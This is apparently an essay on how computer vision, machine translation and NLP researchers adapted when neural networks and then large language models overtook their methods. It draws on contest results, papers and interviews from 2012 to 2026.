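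The Tokyo team won the dog task using Fisher vectors. The results for that task don't include the Toronto team, so they don't show whether its network would have done better.

### The workshop in Florence

The organisers sent the teams preliminary results on 8 October, which gave the losing teams four days to absorb them before a public workshop in Florence. ImageNet (2012) lists talks by Oxford, Tokyo and Toronto, in that order, followed by half an hour of discussion.

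Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, quote an anonymous vision researcher describing the scene. The room was packed, and the field's leading figures objected that the method would not work for recognising objects. Someone asked whether the network's answers would stay the same if the image moved, and LeCun answered for the presenter from the back of the room. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. The witness thought the result had wrecked ten years of intelligence, tuning and sophistication.

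This is a colourful account from more than five years later, and parts of it are wrong. The witness gives Toronto's error as 17%, which was the network's error on the 2010 contest's photographs, leaves out Tokyo's 26.2%, and describes the presenter as about 17 years old. But other sources support the main points. Understanding AI also describes a standing-room crowd, and reports that LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result proof. Li had thought neural networks were obsolete, and had begun to wonder whether her dataset was too hard for existing methods.

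Many vision researchers had objected to neural networks on principle, as well as for their low scores. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Their account is not neutral, but Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who was one of the sceptics, gives a similar one in *What led computer vision to deep learning?* (2017). He had told Hinton that convincing the vision community would require results on the real-world datasets it used. After AlexNet was presented in Florence, Malik and others still doubted whether success at classifying whole images would extend to tasks such as detection, whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether gradient descent could be trusted to find good weights.

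### Ross Girshick and R-CNN

Ross Girshick, one of the people who tested the first of these doubts, specialized in the method most at risk, the deformable part model. A University of Washington (2014) course presentation credits him with the 2011 version of the model, which served as a standard baseline for detection. At Berkeley, he worked with Malik, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell, who had helped develop a way of comparing sets of handcrafted features. They presented their system, R-CNN, in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). Most of the system's steps came from earlier vision research.

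| Step | What R-CNN did | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Propose boxes | Selective search picked about 2,000 regions that might contain an object | The Amsterdam visual-word system |
| Describe each box | A network turned it into 4,096 numbers | AlexNet, with further training on detection data |
| Name the object | One linear support vector machine per class | Standard practice with handcrafted features |
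| Choose negative examples | Training concentrated on background boxes that the classifier wrongly accepted | Earlier detectors, including part models |
| Correct the box | A regression adjusted its position and size | Part models |
| Remove duplicates | Boxes that overlapped a higher-scoring one were dropped | Earlier detectors |

The team tested R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2010, a detection benchmark with 20 classes. A detector ranks its boxes by confidence. Average precision measures how well it puts correct boxes ahead of false alarms while still finding most of the objects, and mean average precision is the mean of this score over all classes. R-CNN scored 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for part models, 35.1% for the Amsterdam visual words, and 40.4% for the leading system at the time, which combined part models with other methods.

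The visual-words system is the best comparison because it used the same proposed regions as R-CNN. Without the box correction, R-CNN scored 50.2%, so about 15 points of its lead came from the network and its training. Both better features and extra data contributed to that gain. R-CNN's network had first learned from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while PASCAL had far too few to train a large network from scratch. One of the paper's main contributions was to train on a big dataset and then adjust the weights on a small one, a step called fine-tuning that added eight points by itself.

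Experience with detectors also helped in less obvious ways, such as deciding whether a box that only partly overlaps a car should count as an example of background. Girshick and colleagues tried several cut-offs and settled on an overlap of 0.3. Using 0.5, as the Amsterdam system had, lowered the score by five points, and using zero lowered it by four.

Networks without this kind of help could do badly. Girshick and colleagues cite a system by Szegedy and others that used a network to predict the positions of boxes directly. It scored 30.5% on the 2007 version of PASCAL, compared with 33.7% for part models in the Washington presentation and 58.5% for R-CNN. Scores also varied widely in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest. Amsterdam led the original entries with 22.6%, ahead of a Toronto entry with 11.5% and one from Illinois with 1.0%, though all three used convolutional networks. R-CNN later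 scored 31.4% on the same test. These systems differed in many ways, so the scores can't isolate the value of experience, but they make it hard to argue that the gains came from the network alone.

That advantage lasted about two years. In *Fast R-CNN* (2015), Girshick moved classification and box correction into the network, which made a large detector nine times faster to train and 213 times faster to run. The system still needed handcrafted region proposals. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection*, call these the missing piece, which their Faster R-CNN, also from 2015, replaced with a small network. Girshick co-wrote Faster R-CNN, so he helped remove the older components his first network detector had relied on.

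### What happened to the teams that lost

Girshick's story is well known because he succeeded. The teams that Toronto beat are a better sample in one respect, because they were listed for entering a contest in 2012, regardless of what they did later. ImageNet's results page names 25 people on six teams, including Jena, which entered only the dog task.

Oxford's change of method is the clearest. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, two of the four members of Oxford's 2012 team, developed VGG16, the large network in *Fast R-CNN*. Zisserman had co-written the 2003 paper that introduced visual words, so he had been a leading researcher under the old method and had lost with it before helping to produce one of the standard networks. The 2015 programme of ICLR, a conference on learned representations, lists that work and a paper on reading text in images by Simonyan, Zisserman, their 2012 teammate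 Andrea Vedaldi and Max Jaderberg. It gives the second paper's affiliations as Oxford and Google DeepMind, which suggests that some of the group were already moving to DeepMind as well as learning the new method. In 2017 Vedaldi signed an editorial on deep learning for vision with Girshick, Malik and six others.

The Amsterdam group switched even sooner, as its 2013 detection entry shows. While the group was learning to build networks, other researchers made its selective search method part of R-CNN, one of the new systems.

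Florent Perronnin of Xerox probably had the most to lose. He had helped develop the Fisher vectors used in the winning entry of 2011. In 2012 he was on two of the losing teams, and the Tokyo, Oxford and Amsterdam teams all relied on his approach. Tatsuya Harada of the Tokyo team was in a similar position, because his group's entry drew on a new handcrafted feature that he was publishing at NIPS 2012, where the AlexNet paper also appeared.

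The records of the contest and of these later conferences don't cover what Perronnin and Harada did next. They show three Oxford members working in deep learning by 2015 and the Amsterdam group by 2013, though the 2013 results name only the team, not its members. The employers and research of 19 of the 25 people in 2017 remain untraced, including all seven from Tokyo and all four from Jena. The records of the three Oxford members also stop before 2022. Absence from these records doesn't show that someone left the field, so the sample can't give a rate of retraining, and the cases that are easy to trace are again the successful ones.

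It is also a sample of strong groups. Deng and colleagues counted 107 registrations for the contest but only 30 submissions, several of them from the same team. The results leave out researchers who registered but lacked the computers or time to process a million photographs. These researchers may have had more trouble learning to train networks than people at Oxford or INRIA did.

The best-known feature engineers kept their reputations after neural networks replaced their methods as the leading approach to recognition. According to the history by Ren and colleagues, vision conferences gave awards for influential older papers to HOG in 2015, visual words in 2017 and deformable part models in 2018.

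### Doubts that remained

Experiments answered two of the doubts raised in Florence fairly quickly. R-CNN showed that the network's features worked for detection. It also used a separate implementation of AlexNet whose error, counting only the first guess, was within 2.2 percentage points of the original's, so researchers outside Toronto could closely reproduce the result. Malik wrote that the evidence was quite clear within a year or two.

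The worry about gradient descent was that nothing guaranteed it would find good weights. By 2017 there was plenty of evidence that it did, but still no convincing theory of why. Malik was content to leave that to theorists while experimenters carried on. A researcher who had rejected networks in 2011 for lack of a guarantee would have been right that the theory was missing, but would still have chosen the wrong method.

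Benchmark scores could not answer the older complaint that networks gave no insight into how vision works. In June 2013, LeCun (2013) attributed some of the resistance to self-interest, because feature engineering was the "bread-and-butter" of much of the field. That may be partly right, but the complaint was also about the purpose of research, and some people kept making it after accepting the results. In The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, vision researchers complained that it had become difficult to publish anything that did not involve neural networks, and that courses often ignored older techniques.

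The new methods required different skills, which suited different people. Designers now chose the number of layers, the connections between them and the training settings, largely by trial and error. One researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues said that reading papers about these systems was frightening and that he was too old for it. He was used to papers with three equations that made sense to him, but these read more like programs, with a hundred components and ten ways to connect each one. He felt this way even though he, like the study's other two interviewees, had taken part in the revival of neural networks. Researchers who had spent their careers on handcrafted features may well have found the change harder.

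The vision researcher Alyosha Efros said that teaching suffered as well. In an interview with RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2018 Daily*, he said that many junior researchers had never heard of David Marr, whose theory of vision had shaped the field in the 1980s. He was glad that talented people were going to companies, but worried that universities would run out of people to teach the next generation.

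## Machine translation researchers and two changes of method

Translation researchers had to change methods twice in about ten years. Around 2015, neural networks trained to translate replaced phrase-based translation. By 2025, a general-purpose large language model (LLM) had overtaken systems built only for translation. Google had alarmed the field in 2005 by pulling far ahead of university groups that used the same method, so many researchers already knew what it was like to be overtaken.

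### How phrase-based translation worked

A phrase-based system learned to translate sentences such as the German "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") from a large collection of sentences and their human translations. Nobody had marked which German word matched which English one, so a program estimated these matches, called a word alignment. If "dich" often occurred in sentences whose translations contained "you", the program linked the two words. It then recounted using the new links, and repeated this until the links stopped changing.

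A second program collected matching phrases from the aligned sentences, such as "um dich herum" and "around you", and counted them. If people had translated "um dich herum" 100 times, 70 of them as "around you", that pair got a probability of 0.7. The full list of pairs is called the phrase table.

As in speech recognition, a language model estimated which sentences are likely from counts of short word sequences, called n-grams:

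P(you | look around) = count("look around you") / count("look around")

This takes only English text, which is far more plentiful than translations. The system then gave each possible translation a weighted score:

score = λ₁ log P(phrases) + λ₂ log P(English) + λ₃ × reordering + λ₄ × length

For "schaue", the phrase table might give "see" a probability of 0.5 and "look" 0.4. If "around you" has a probability of 0.7, the phrases in "see around you" score 0.35 and those in "look around you" score 0.28. If the language model makes "look around you" 20 times as probable as "see around you", its overall score is 16 times as high when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and the other terms match. In 2003 Franz Och published a method for choosing the weights that gave the best results on an automatic measure such as BLEU. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the share of short word sequences in the output that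 also occur in a human translation.

Finally, a decoder built the translation one phrase at a time. Like a speech decoder, it kept only a limited number of promising partial results, called the beam. It copied words that it could not find in the phrase table. For example, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), a phrase-based system trained only on medical texts translated the example sentence as "Schaue by dich around".

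### The gap between laboratories, 2005 to 2013

In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Cho and colleagues argue that the field's first era of large language models began with these n-gram counts. Och joined Google in 2004 and published nothing new until an invited talk the next year. His results slide showed accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the language model's training text doubled. The largest system used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. Google had the same kind of model as everyone else, but far more text and computers.

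One of the paper's four authors, who was in the audience, recalled almost twenty years later that professors feared for their grant applications, PhD students thought their dissertations had become irrelevant, and many people considered moving to a company or another field. This is one person's memory, and the author named nobody who left.

Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for about eight years. University groups pooled resources and shared free software, including Moses, a phrase-based toolkit published in 2007, and later KenLM, a library that made very large n-gram models practical on ordinary machines. In 2013 a university group with modest hardware clearly won translation into English at WMT, the field's yearly contest.

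Some of the field's problems lasted much longer. Google's new system had started with only Arabic and English because most language pairs had too few translated texts to learn from. Saphra and colleagues point out that machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages when they wrote. BLEU scores did not always match human judgements, and human judges did not reliably agree with each other. Researchers who collected data or studied evaluation therefore had work that did not depend on the phrase table.

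Researchers who tried to add grammar and meaning to statistical translation were less fortunate. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, but its system was still a phrase-based lookup table when the company retired it. According to the paper, none of this work produced a lasting invention based on grammar or meaning.

### One network instead of many parts

The replacement was an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time, using the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far:

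P(translation | source) = P(word₁ | source) × P(word₂ | word₁, source) × …

In the example, the decoder would first choose "Look", then "around" given "Look", then "you" given both. A learned attention mechanism, similar to word alignment, sets how much each source word counts at each step. Training adjusts all these parts together, so nobody has to build a phrase table or tune the λs.

According to Saphra and colleagues, the idea dates from 1997, and Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom revived it in 2013, once graphics processors had made such networks easier to train. A related idea, using a small neural network as the language model inside a statistical system, dates from 2006 but gained little support until 2014, when a paper on it won a best-paper award at the field's main conference. Neural systems then swept the WMT contests of 2015 and 2016. Google announced its switch in 2016, and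 research on statistical translation quickly faded. By 2017, according to Koehn and Knowles, the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization had also adopted neural systems.

The scores were closer than this speed suggests. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system on 386 million words of English with Spanish translations. The neural system scored 31.1 BLEU and the phrase-based one 28.4. Giving the phrase-based system a much bigger language model, Google's remedy from 2005, raised its score to 30.4, closing most of the gap. On German to English, a neural model with the University of Edinburgh's 2016 training settings and a phrase-based one with Johns Hopkins University's settings both scored 34.5, although the neural decoder kept only one partial translation at a time. BLEU may also overrate phrase-based systems, because it rewards matching phrases. From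 these scores alone, a specialist could have thought that phrase-based translation would stay competitive for a few more years.

### The weaknesses of 2017 and what became of them

Philipp Koehn co-wrote one of the old method's founding papers, published in 2003, and the paper on Moses. He and Rebecca Knowles tested six weaknesses of neural translation. Later evidence suggests that researchers have overcome some of these weaknesses and only reduced others.

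Neural systems did badly on unfamiliar subjects. One trained on medical texts scored 3.9 BLEU on legal texts, while the phrase-based equivalent scored 10.2. Their errors were also harder to spot. A neural system trained on the Koran translated "Schaue um dich herum" as "Take heed of your own souls", which a reader could easily believe. Unfamiliar subjects are less of a problem now, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the best systems still struggled with specialist terms and non-standard writing.

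Neural systems also needed more data than phrase-based ones. With about 400,000 words of training text, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system pulled ahead only at about 15 million words. Models that learn many languages together have since made great progress on languages with little training text. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a translation model that AI judges scored at about 92 out of 100 on 64 less common languages paired with Chinese or English. The previous version, which had not covered most of those languages, scored about 66. Even so, one entrant in the 2026 contest built its system for English and Northern Sami from dictionaries and rules, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a listing of that year's conference programme.

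Length is no longer much of an obstacle for neural systems. In 2017 phrase-based systems did better than neural ones on sentences of more than 60 word pieces, and neural translations of sentences above 80 were about 14% too short. By 2025 the contest used whole documents, and the literary ones, which were by far the longest, were the easiest to translate.

Koehn and Knowles found that their neural system handled rare words better than their phrase-based one, contrary to what many people believed. It correctly translated 60.1% of words it had never seen in training, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system, because it split them into pieces it knew. But it left out more words, 3,769 of 64,379 compared with 2,274. Omissions remained common for years. Tencent found omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, and reports that its new model reduced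 that share by 74%.

The attention mechanism's links between words matched those of a standard alignment program for 72% to 78% of words in five language directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. The German-to-English translations were still good, so the mismatch mattered mainly to researchers who wanted to use the links for something else.

The sixth weakness was in the search. Phrase-based translations usually got better when the decoder considered more options, but neural ones got worse once the beam size passed a point between 4 and about 30, depending on the languages. The translation with the highest score was often too short. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in *In the Blind*. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to choose the best version of each. In 154 cases, a language-detection program flagged the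 chosen version as being in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. The team was able to fix this with a penalty for the wrong language because they had checked for it.

Koehn and Knowles mentioned a seventh problem but did not test it. It was hard to tell why a network had chosen a word, and this has not become easier with LLMs.

### Who made the first switch

The ten people who wrote the report on the 2013 contest make a better sample than a list of famous successes, because that group was set before the new method took over. Five of them (Ondřej Bojar, Barry Haddow, Koehn, Christof Monz and Matt Post) have papers in the 2026 programme that Machine Translate lists. A sixth, Christian Federmann, co-developed a 2023 method for scoring translations with an LLM. The later work of the other four has not been traced. People who organise a contest are unusually committed to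 their field, so the share of ordinary researchers who stayed was probably lower.

Moses had 14 authors. Three of them, Koehn, Bojar and Hieu Hoang, are in the 2026 programme. Of the others, Alexandra Birch co-wrote Edinburgh's neural entry in 2016, and Marcello Federico co-wrote a comparison of neural and phrase-based translation that year. Some of the remaining nine may have been students for whom Moses was one project among several, and absence from a conference programme does not show that someone gave up research.

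The Edinburgh group entered both a statistical system and a neural one in 2016, and Haddow and Rico Sennrich worked on both. They could compare the methods on the same test before committing to one. With Birch, they also published the technique of splitting words into pieces, which helped networks handle rare words. Knowing that German forms long compounds, and that new ones will always appear, was as useful with a network as it had been with a phrase table.

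Google's papers suggest a bigger change of personnel. Five people wrote its 2007 paper on very large n-gram models and 31 wrote the 2016 paper on its neural system, but only Jeffrey Dean co-wrote both. That could mean that neural specialists took over, or just that the later paper credited people from a different part of the company.

Hermann Ney stayed in machine translation through both changes of method, as he did in speech recognition. He and Och published work on statistical translation in 2003, and he co-authored a 2026 paper on fine-tuning LLMs to translate.

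These records show what people worked on, but rarely why. Och's reason for joining Google is undocumented, though access to text and computers is a plausible guess. The contest results were an obvious reason to retrain, but whether they persuaded any particular person is also a guess. The best-documented motives are the fears that Och's talk caused in 2005, ten years before the change of method, and those fears were about a change of scale.

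### General models against translation systems

Since the second change, dedicated translation systems have often been LLMs with extra training. Most of the 36 entries in the 2025 contest used LLMs, usually fine-tuned to translate. Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators mark translation errors in 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, beat the other models in 14 of them. The entry Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic rankings for all but one pair, but the annotators placed it considerably lower.

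The 2026 contest gave a similar result. Kanojia and colleagues had entered their selected translations, which the contest's annotators scored out of 100. Selected translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about two points of each of the six strongest entries. Those from five open models, mostly built for translation, scored 14 to 17 points below all six on the same passages. The open models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, so their size may explain as much of the difference as their specialisation. Their translations had also been selected using automatic scores, which were poor at identifying bad ones.

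Newer dedicated models seem closer. *Hy-MT3* gives these scores on the 2026 test set, from two methods that use AI judges. The general models here used "thinking" mode, reasoning before they answered.

| System | Kind | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | General | 87.1 | 79.2 |
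| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | Translation | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation | 66.5 | 67.0 |

On TransRubric, the general models score clearly higher, but Tencent designed that method, and DeepSeek's model, the top scorer, is also one of its two judges. On GEMBA, which uses a different judge, the two best translation models score about the same as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude. The translation models also need much less computing to run. Tencent says that its largest one, which uses 3 billion weights at a time, beats some models that need more than 30 times the computing.

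Evaluations disagree on whether the best systems now translate better than people. In 2025, human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. When Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the 2026 annotators' scores, people translating from scratch came first, although they had worked on only a few of the language pairs. An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave translations made from scratch by people an average rank of 13.3, and machine output corrected by a person an average rank of 1.3. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined systems from the 2024 contest with a more detailed method and found that machthe machine translations were more accurate than the human translation.

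### Does the parallel with 2005 hold?

Saphra and colleagues draw hope from the first gap because it closed. The comparison with LLMs is weakest on how quickly others could catch up. Each further gain from n-grams needed twice as much text, so Google's progress slowed while ordinary computers improved. But the computing used to train LLMs has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than hardware improves. Saphra and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the first gap was not bound to close.

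The first gap also involved only one part of the system. A university group could add KenLM to a translation system it had built and understood, but an LLM does the whole translation itself. The winners who caught up in 2013 did not stay ahead for long, because neural networks were sweeping the contest two years later.

University groups have nevertheless stayed competitive by building on LLMs. The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry was among the six strongest, roughly 1.5 to 3 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the comparisons by Kanojia and colleagues. Monz, who had helped run the contest since 2006, was on the team. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes prompts for a model to translate a text and then produce a better translation, and prompts for a judge model to choose between two versions. For this part of the work, the team needed to know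 how to recognise a good translation but did not need to train a large model.

The other half of the argument, that some problems outlast the methods, fits the evidence well. The 2026 programme has sessions on judging translation quality, using the right technical terms, and test sets that expose gender bias or unwanted refusals to translate. Several groups work on languages with little text, including Belarusian, Ladin and Chakma. Koehn published the Europarl collection of translated parliamentary debates in 2005, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper describing eight new or extended open datasets (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025, in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*).

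Other work exists only because of LLMs. The conference's page, WMT (2026), lists a task on making them small enough to use for translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, which Koehn also helped to run, that tests LLMs in 30 languages on reasoning, summarising and open-ended writing as well as translation. Translation researchers who take part now work on much the same problems as other language-processing researchers.

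## Language researchers after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Researchers had divided language processing into many tasks, including translation. Between 2018 and 2022, three general models took over most of the tasks other than translation. Google's BERT (October 2018) replaced specialists' separate designs for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3 (June 2020) could do many of the tasks when given a few examples, and ChatGPT (November 2022) could do them on request. Language researchers had fewer tasks to move to than the specialists in Gaussian mixtures, because the model that took over their task had usually taken over related ones too.

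### A field divided by task

Each language task had its own datasets, benchmarks and specialists. Sentiment analysis decides whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Summarisation shortens a document, and question answering finds or writes the answer to a question. Parsing works out a sentence's grammatical structure, for example that "the dog" is the subject of "slept" in "the dog that chased the cat slept". The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the field's main conferences. In ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), its student workshop's subject areas still include all four tasks, alongside a newer one called "Large Language Models".

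Sentiment analysis shows how specialists' work changed. To label film reviews as positive or negative, a typical handcrafted system used a linear classifier, like the one for fish, with word counts as its features. If "good" has a weight of 1.2 and "not" has a weight of −0.4, the words "not good" add 0.8 to the score and push it towards positive. Specialists therefore added a rule that joined "not" to the words after it, which made "not_good" a separate feature with its own negative weight. They also compiled lists of positive and negative words, but these did not carry over well between subjects, because a word like "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

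Google had trained BERT to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text. It turns a review into a list of numbers h, a learned representation that already reflects the "not" before "good". The specialist added one layer, with its own weights w and constant b,

P(positive | review) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and fine-tuned the network on labelled reviews. The negation rule and the word lists were no longer needed, but each task still required labelled examples and its own training run. GPT-3 made the training run unnecessary. Because it predicts the next word, a user could write out a few labelled reviews, add a new one, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. ChatGPT needed only an instruction. The specialist still had to decide what the labels meant and check whether the answers were right.

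Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who used to work mainly on sentiment, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the whole field now focused on generating text and that the questions once central to it had become peripheral. Research on Arabic may have shifted in the same way. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) reports fewer papers on sentiment after 2023 and suggests that LLMs have reduced the need for specialised models.

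Parsing declined for a different reason. Many older systems ran a parser first and used its output to work out who did what to whom. BERT and its successors took in the raw sentence, so other tasks no longer needed a parser, whether or not an LLM could parse well. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara, in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Conference on Parsing Technologies* (2025), report that LLMs given standard prompts often produced invalid or inaccurate parses. Accuracy improved when they prompted the model to label each word's part of speech first, as traditional parsing systems had done. Knowledge of parsing was still useful, but few people were using it, and the listing for the *Joint Meeting of Workshops on Syntax (2025)* shows only six papers at that parsing conference.

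In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) measured the decline of parsing research at EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences. They used an LLM to extract each paper's contributions from its abstract, so papers that mention parsing only as background do not count. The share of papers contributing to parsing fell from 5.1% in 2020 to 1.6% in 2022 and 0.1% in 2025.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) seems to contradict this, with almost twice as many papers on a topic labelled "parsing" in 2022–2024 as in 2019–2021. But it covers machine learning and vision as well as language, and it counts papers rather than their share of a growing literature. The label may also include semantic parsing, which turns sentences into database queries or code. The EMNLP figures are probably a better guide to what happened to specialists in grammar.

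### What 19 researchers remembered

Quanta's oral history records how 19 current and former language researchers experienced these years. According to Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), the reporter spent four months on it and was more interested in how the change felt than in scientific results.

Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the University of Washington when BERT came out, recalled that researchers dropped a great many projects. Anna Rogers, then a postdoc, remembered her group concluding that it had to work on BERT because everyone else was.

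GPT-3 was a bigger shock for some. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, though he did not say he had redone a thesis. He described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Potts set out to show with logic questions that GPT-3 was a party trick, but had to admit to his group that it was much more than that.

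Callison-Burch said that GPT-3 had prepared him for ChatGPT, but others were less prepared. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) said that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At EMNLP, about a week after ChatGPT's release, people kept asking what was left to work on, and one asked whether this would be the last such conference.

A few days after Nazneen Rajani gave a keynote talk, Rajani's manager at Hugging Face, a company known for its free language-processing software, called to say that it had fired some of its research team. The remaining researchers had mostly chosen their own projects until then, but now they would either build general models or train them to follow instructions. The manager advised Rajani to pick one. Rajani went on to work on an open reproduction of ChatGPT, which later helped attract investors to Rajani's startup.

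Doctoral students were more vulnerable to the upheaval than tenured professors, and some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, said that students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, because for some topics there was little left to do except apply a language model. Nobody Dugan knew quit, but some students were "quiet quitting", dragging their feet or becoming cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered leaving for industry but decided to stay.

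Dugan was describing one circle of acquaintances, and the oral history as a whole can't show how common it was for researchers to leave. When interviewed, 12 of the 19 worked at universities, five worked elsewhere, and two combined a university post with one at Google. All 19 still worked on language or AI, including Michael, who had become an alignment researcher.

### Cycles of exploiting and exploring

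*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The interviewers chose people from different career stages, places and research areas, asked them to recommend others, and spoke with each for about an hour on how the field had changed. About 69% of the interviewees worked at universities.

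The interviewees described a field that moves in cycles. After an important paper, researchers rush to apply the new method to one task after another, which Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. Once the easy results run out, the explore phase begins, and more people study the method's flaws or look for alternatives until a breakthrough starts another rush. One interviewee with experience in vision compared the papers that followed BERT with those that followed AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet network to a new dataset. If this is right, a displaced specialist who misses the rush can still do useful work later. Several interviewees thought the later work was more interesting, and most considered the early work low-status.

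BERT fits the pattern well, but the field has also become more concentrated with each cycle. In 2019, 21% of papers in the ACL's archive cited GloVe, an earlier set of learned word representations. In 2021, 46.7% cited BERT. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, found that the share of main-conference papers mentioning language models rose from 35% at ACL 2020 to 84% at EMNLP 2023. The interviewees disagreed about whether building ever-larger models was just another exploit phase. Some saw it as a reliable recipe that anyone with enough computers could follow, while a minority thought it was difficult work with surprising results.

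Experienced researchers also lost an advantage in programming. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of their time reimplementing methods from other people's papers. With shared software and pretrained models, a new student could get started in a few weeks instead of six months.

One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning. This is one of the few reports of people leaving, but it is second-hand, and Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that the people they interviewed had succeeded and stayed.

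### What researchers expected in 2022

About six months before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements, and to guess how many of their colleagues would. It analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at ACL venues, about 5% of those who qualified.

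In a survey of language researchers, 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 72% thought the field focused too much on scale.

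Even someone who expected scaling to solve nine out of ten important problems should have disagreed with the statement, so the 17% figure does not show that respondents' forecasts failed. Half the respondents thought linguistic structure would be necessary, yet parsing almost disappeared from EMNLP over the next three years. Either researchers changed their minds or they did not think that working on linguistic structure would help their careers.

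In the survey, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on specific results from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to do so.

The sample was not very representative. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and people in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of members. Many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Some answers differed greatly by location. For example, 61% of respondents in the United States thought a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe.

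### The dispute over understanding

Overall, respondents split 51% to 49% on whether a text-only model could understand language. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns which words tend to follow which, until it can imitate one of them. It has never been on land, so it does not know what the words refer to. The usual reply is that text contains a great deal of information about the world, and that a system that can use it understands language in some useful sense.

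The argument became personal. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, warned of the harms of ever-larger models. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought some of its points were important, including the neglect of most of the world's languages, but told Quanta that the whole community had divided into supporters and opponents of the paper. Students felt they had to choose a side.

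Bender told Quanta that the shift towards chatbots as complete solutions was a dead end. As a forecast of LLMs' abilities, this has turned out badly. In translation, for example, a general LLM had overtaken specialised systems by 2025. Even an opinion column about the limits of LLMs, The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026), describes them as "far more grounded than critics expected". Critics can still point to how inefficiently the models learn, since Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently. This difference matters a lot to a scientist who wants to explain human language, but less to a company with plenty of text and computers.

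Bender's other objections, including those about how AI affects power and work, do not depend on how well the models perform. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has been used for marketing since 1956. In a post that August, Bender (2026) was still urging readers to firmly resist AI.

Rogers, by then a professor in Copenhagen, disputed that the principle had changed. She told Quanta that since the learned word representations of 2013, researchers had been training models on large amounts of text in the hope that this would help with something else. She was not worried about the field, because she did not think anyone had solved language.

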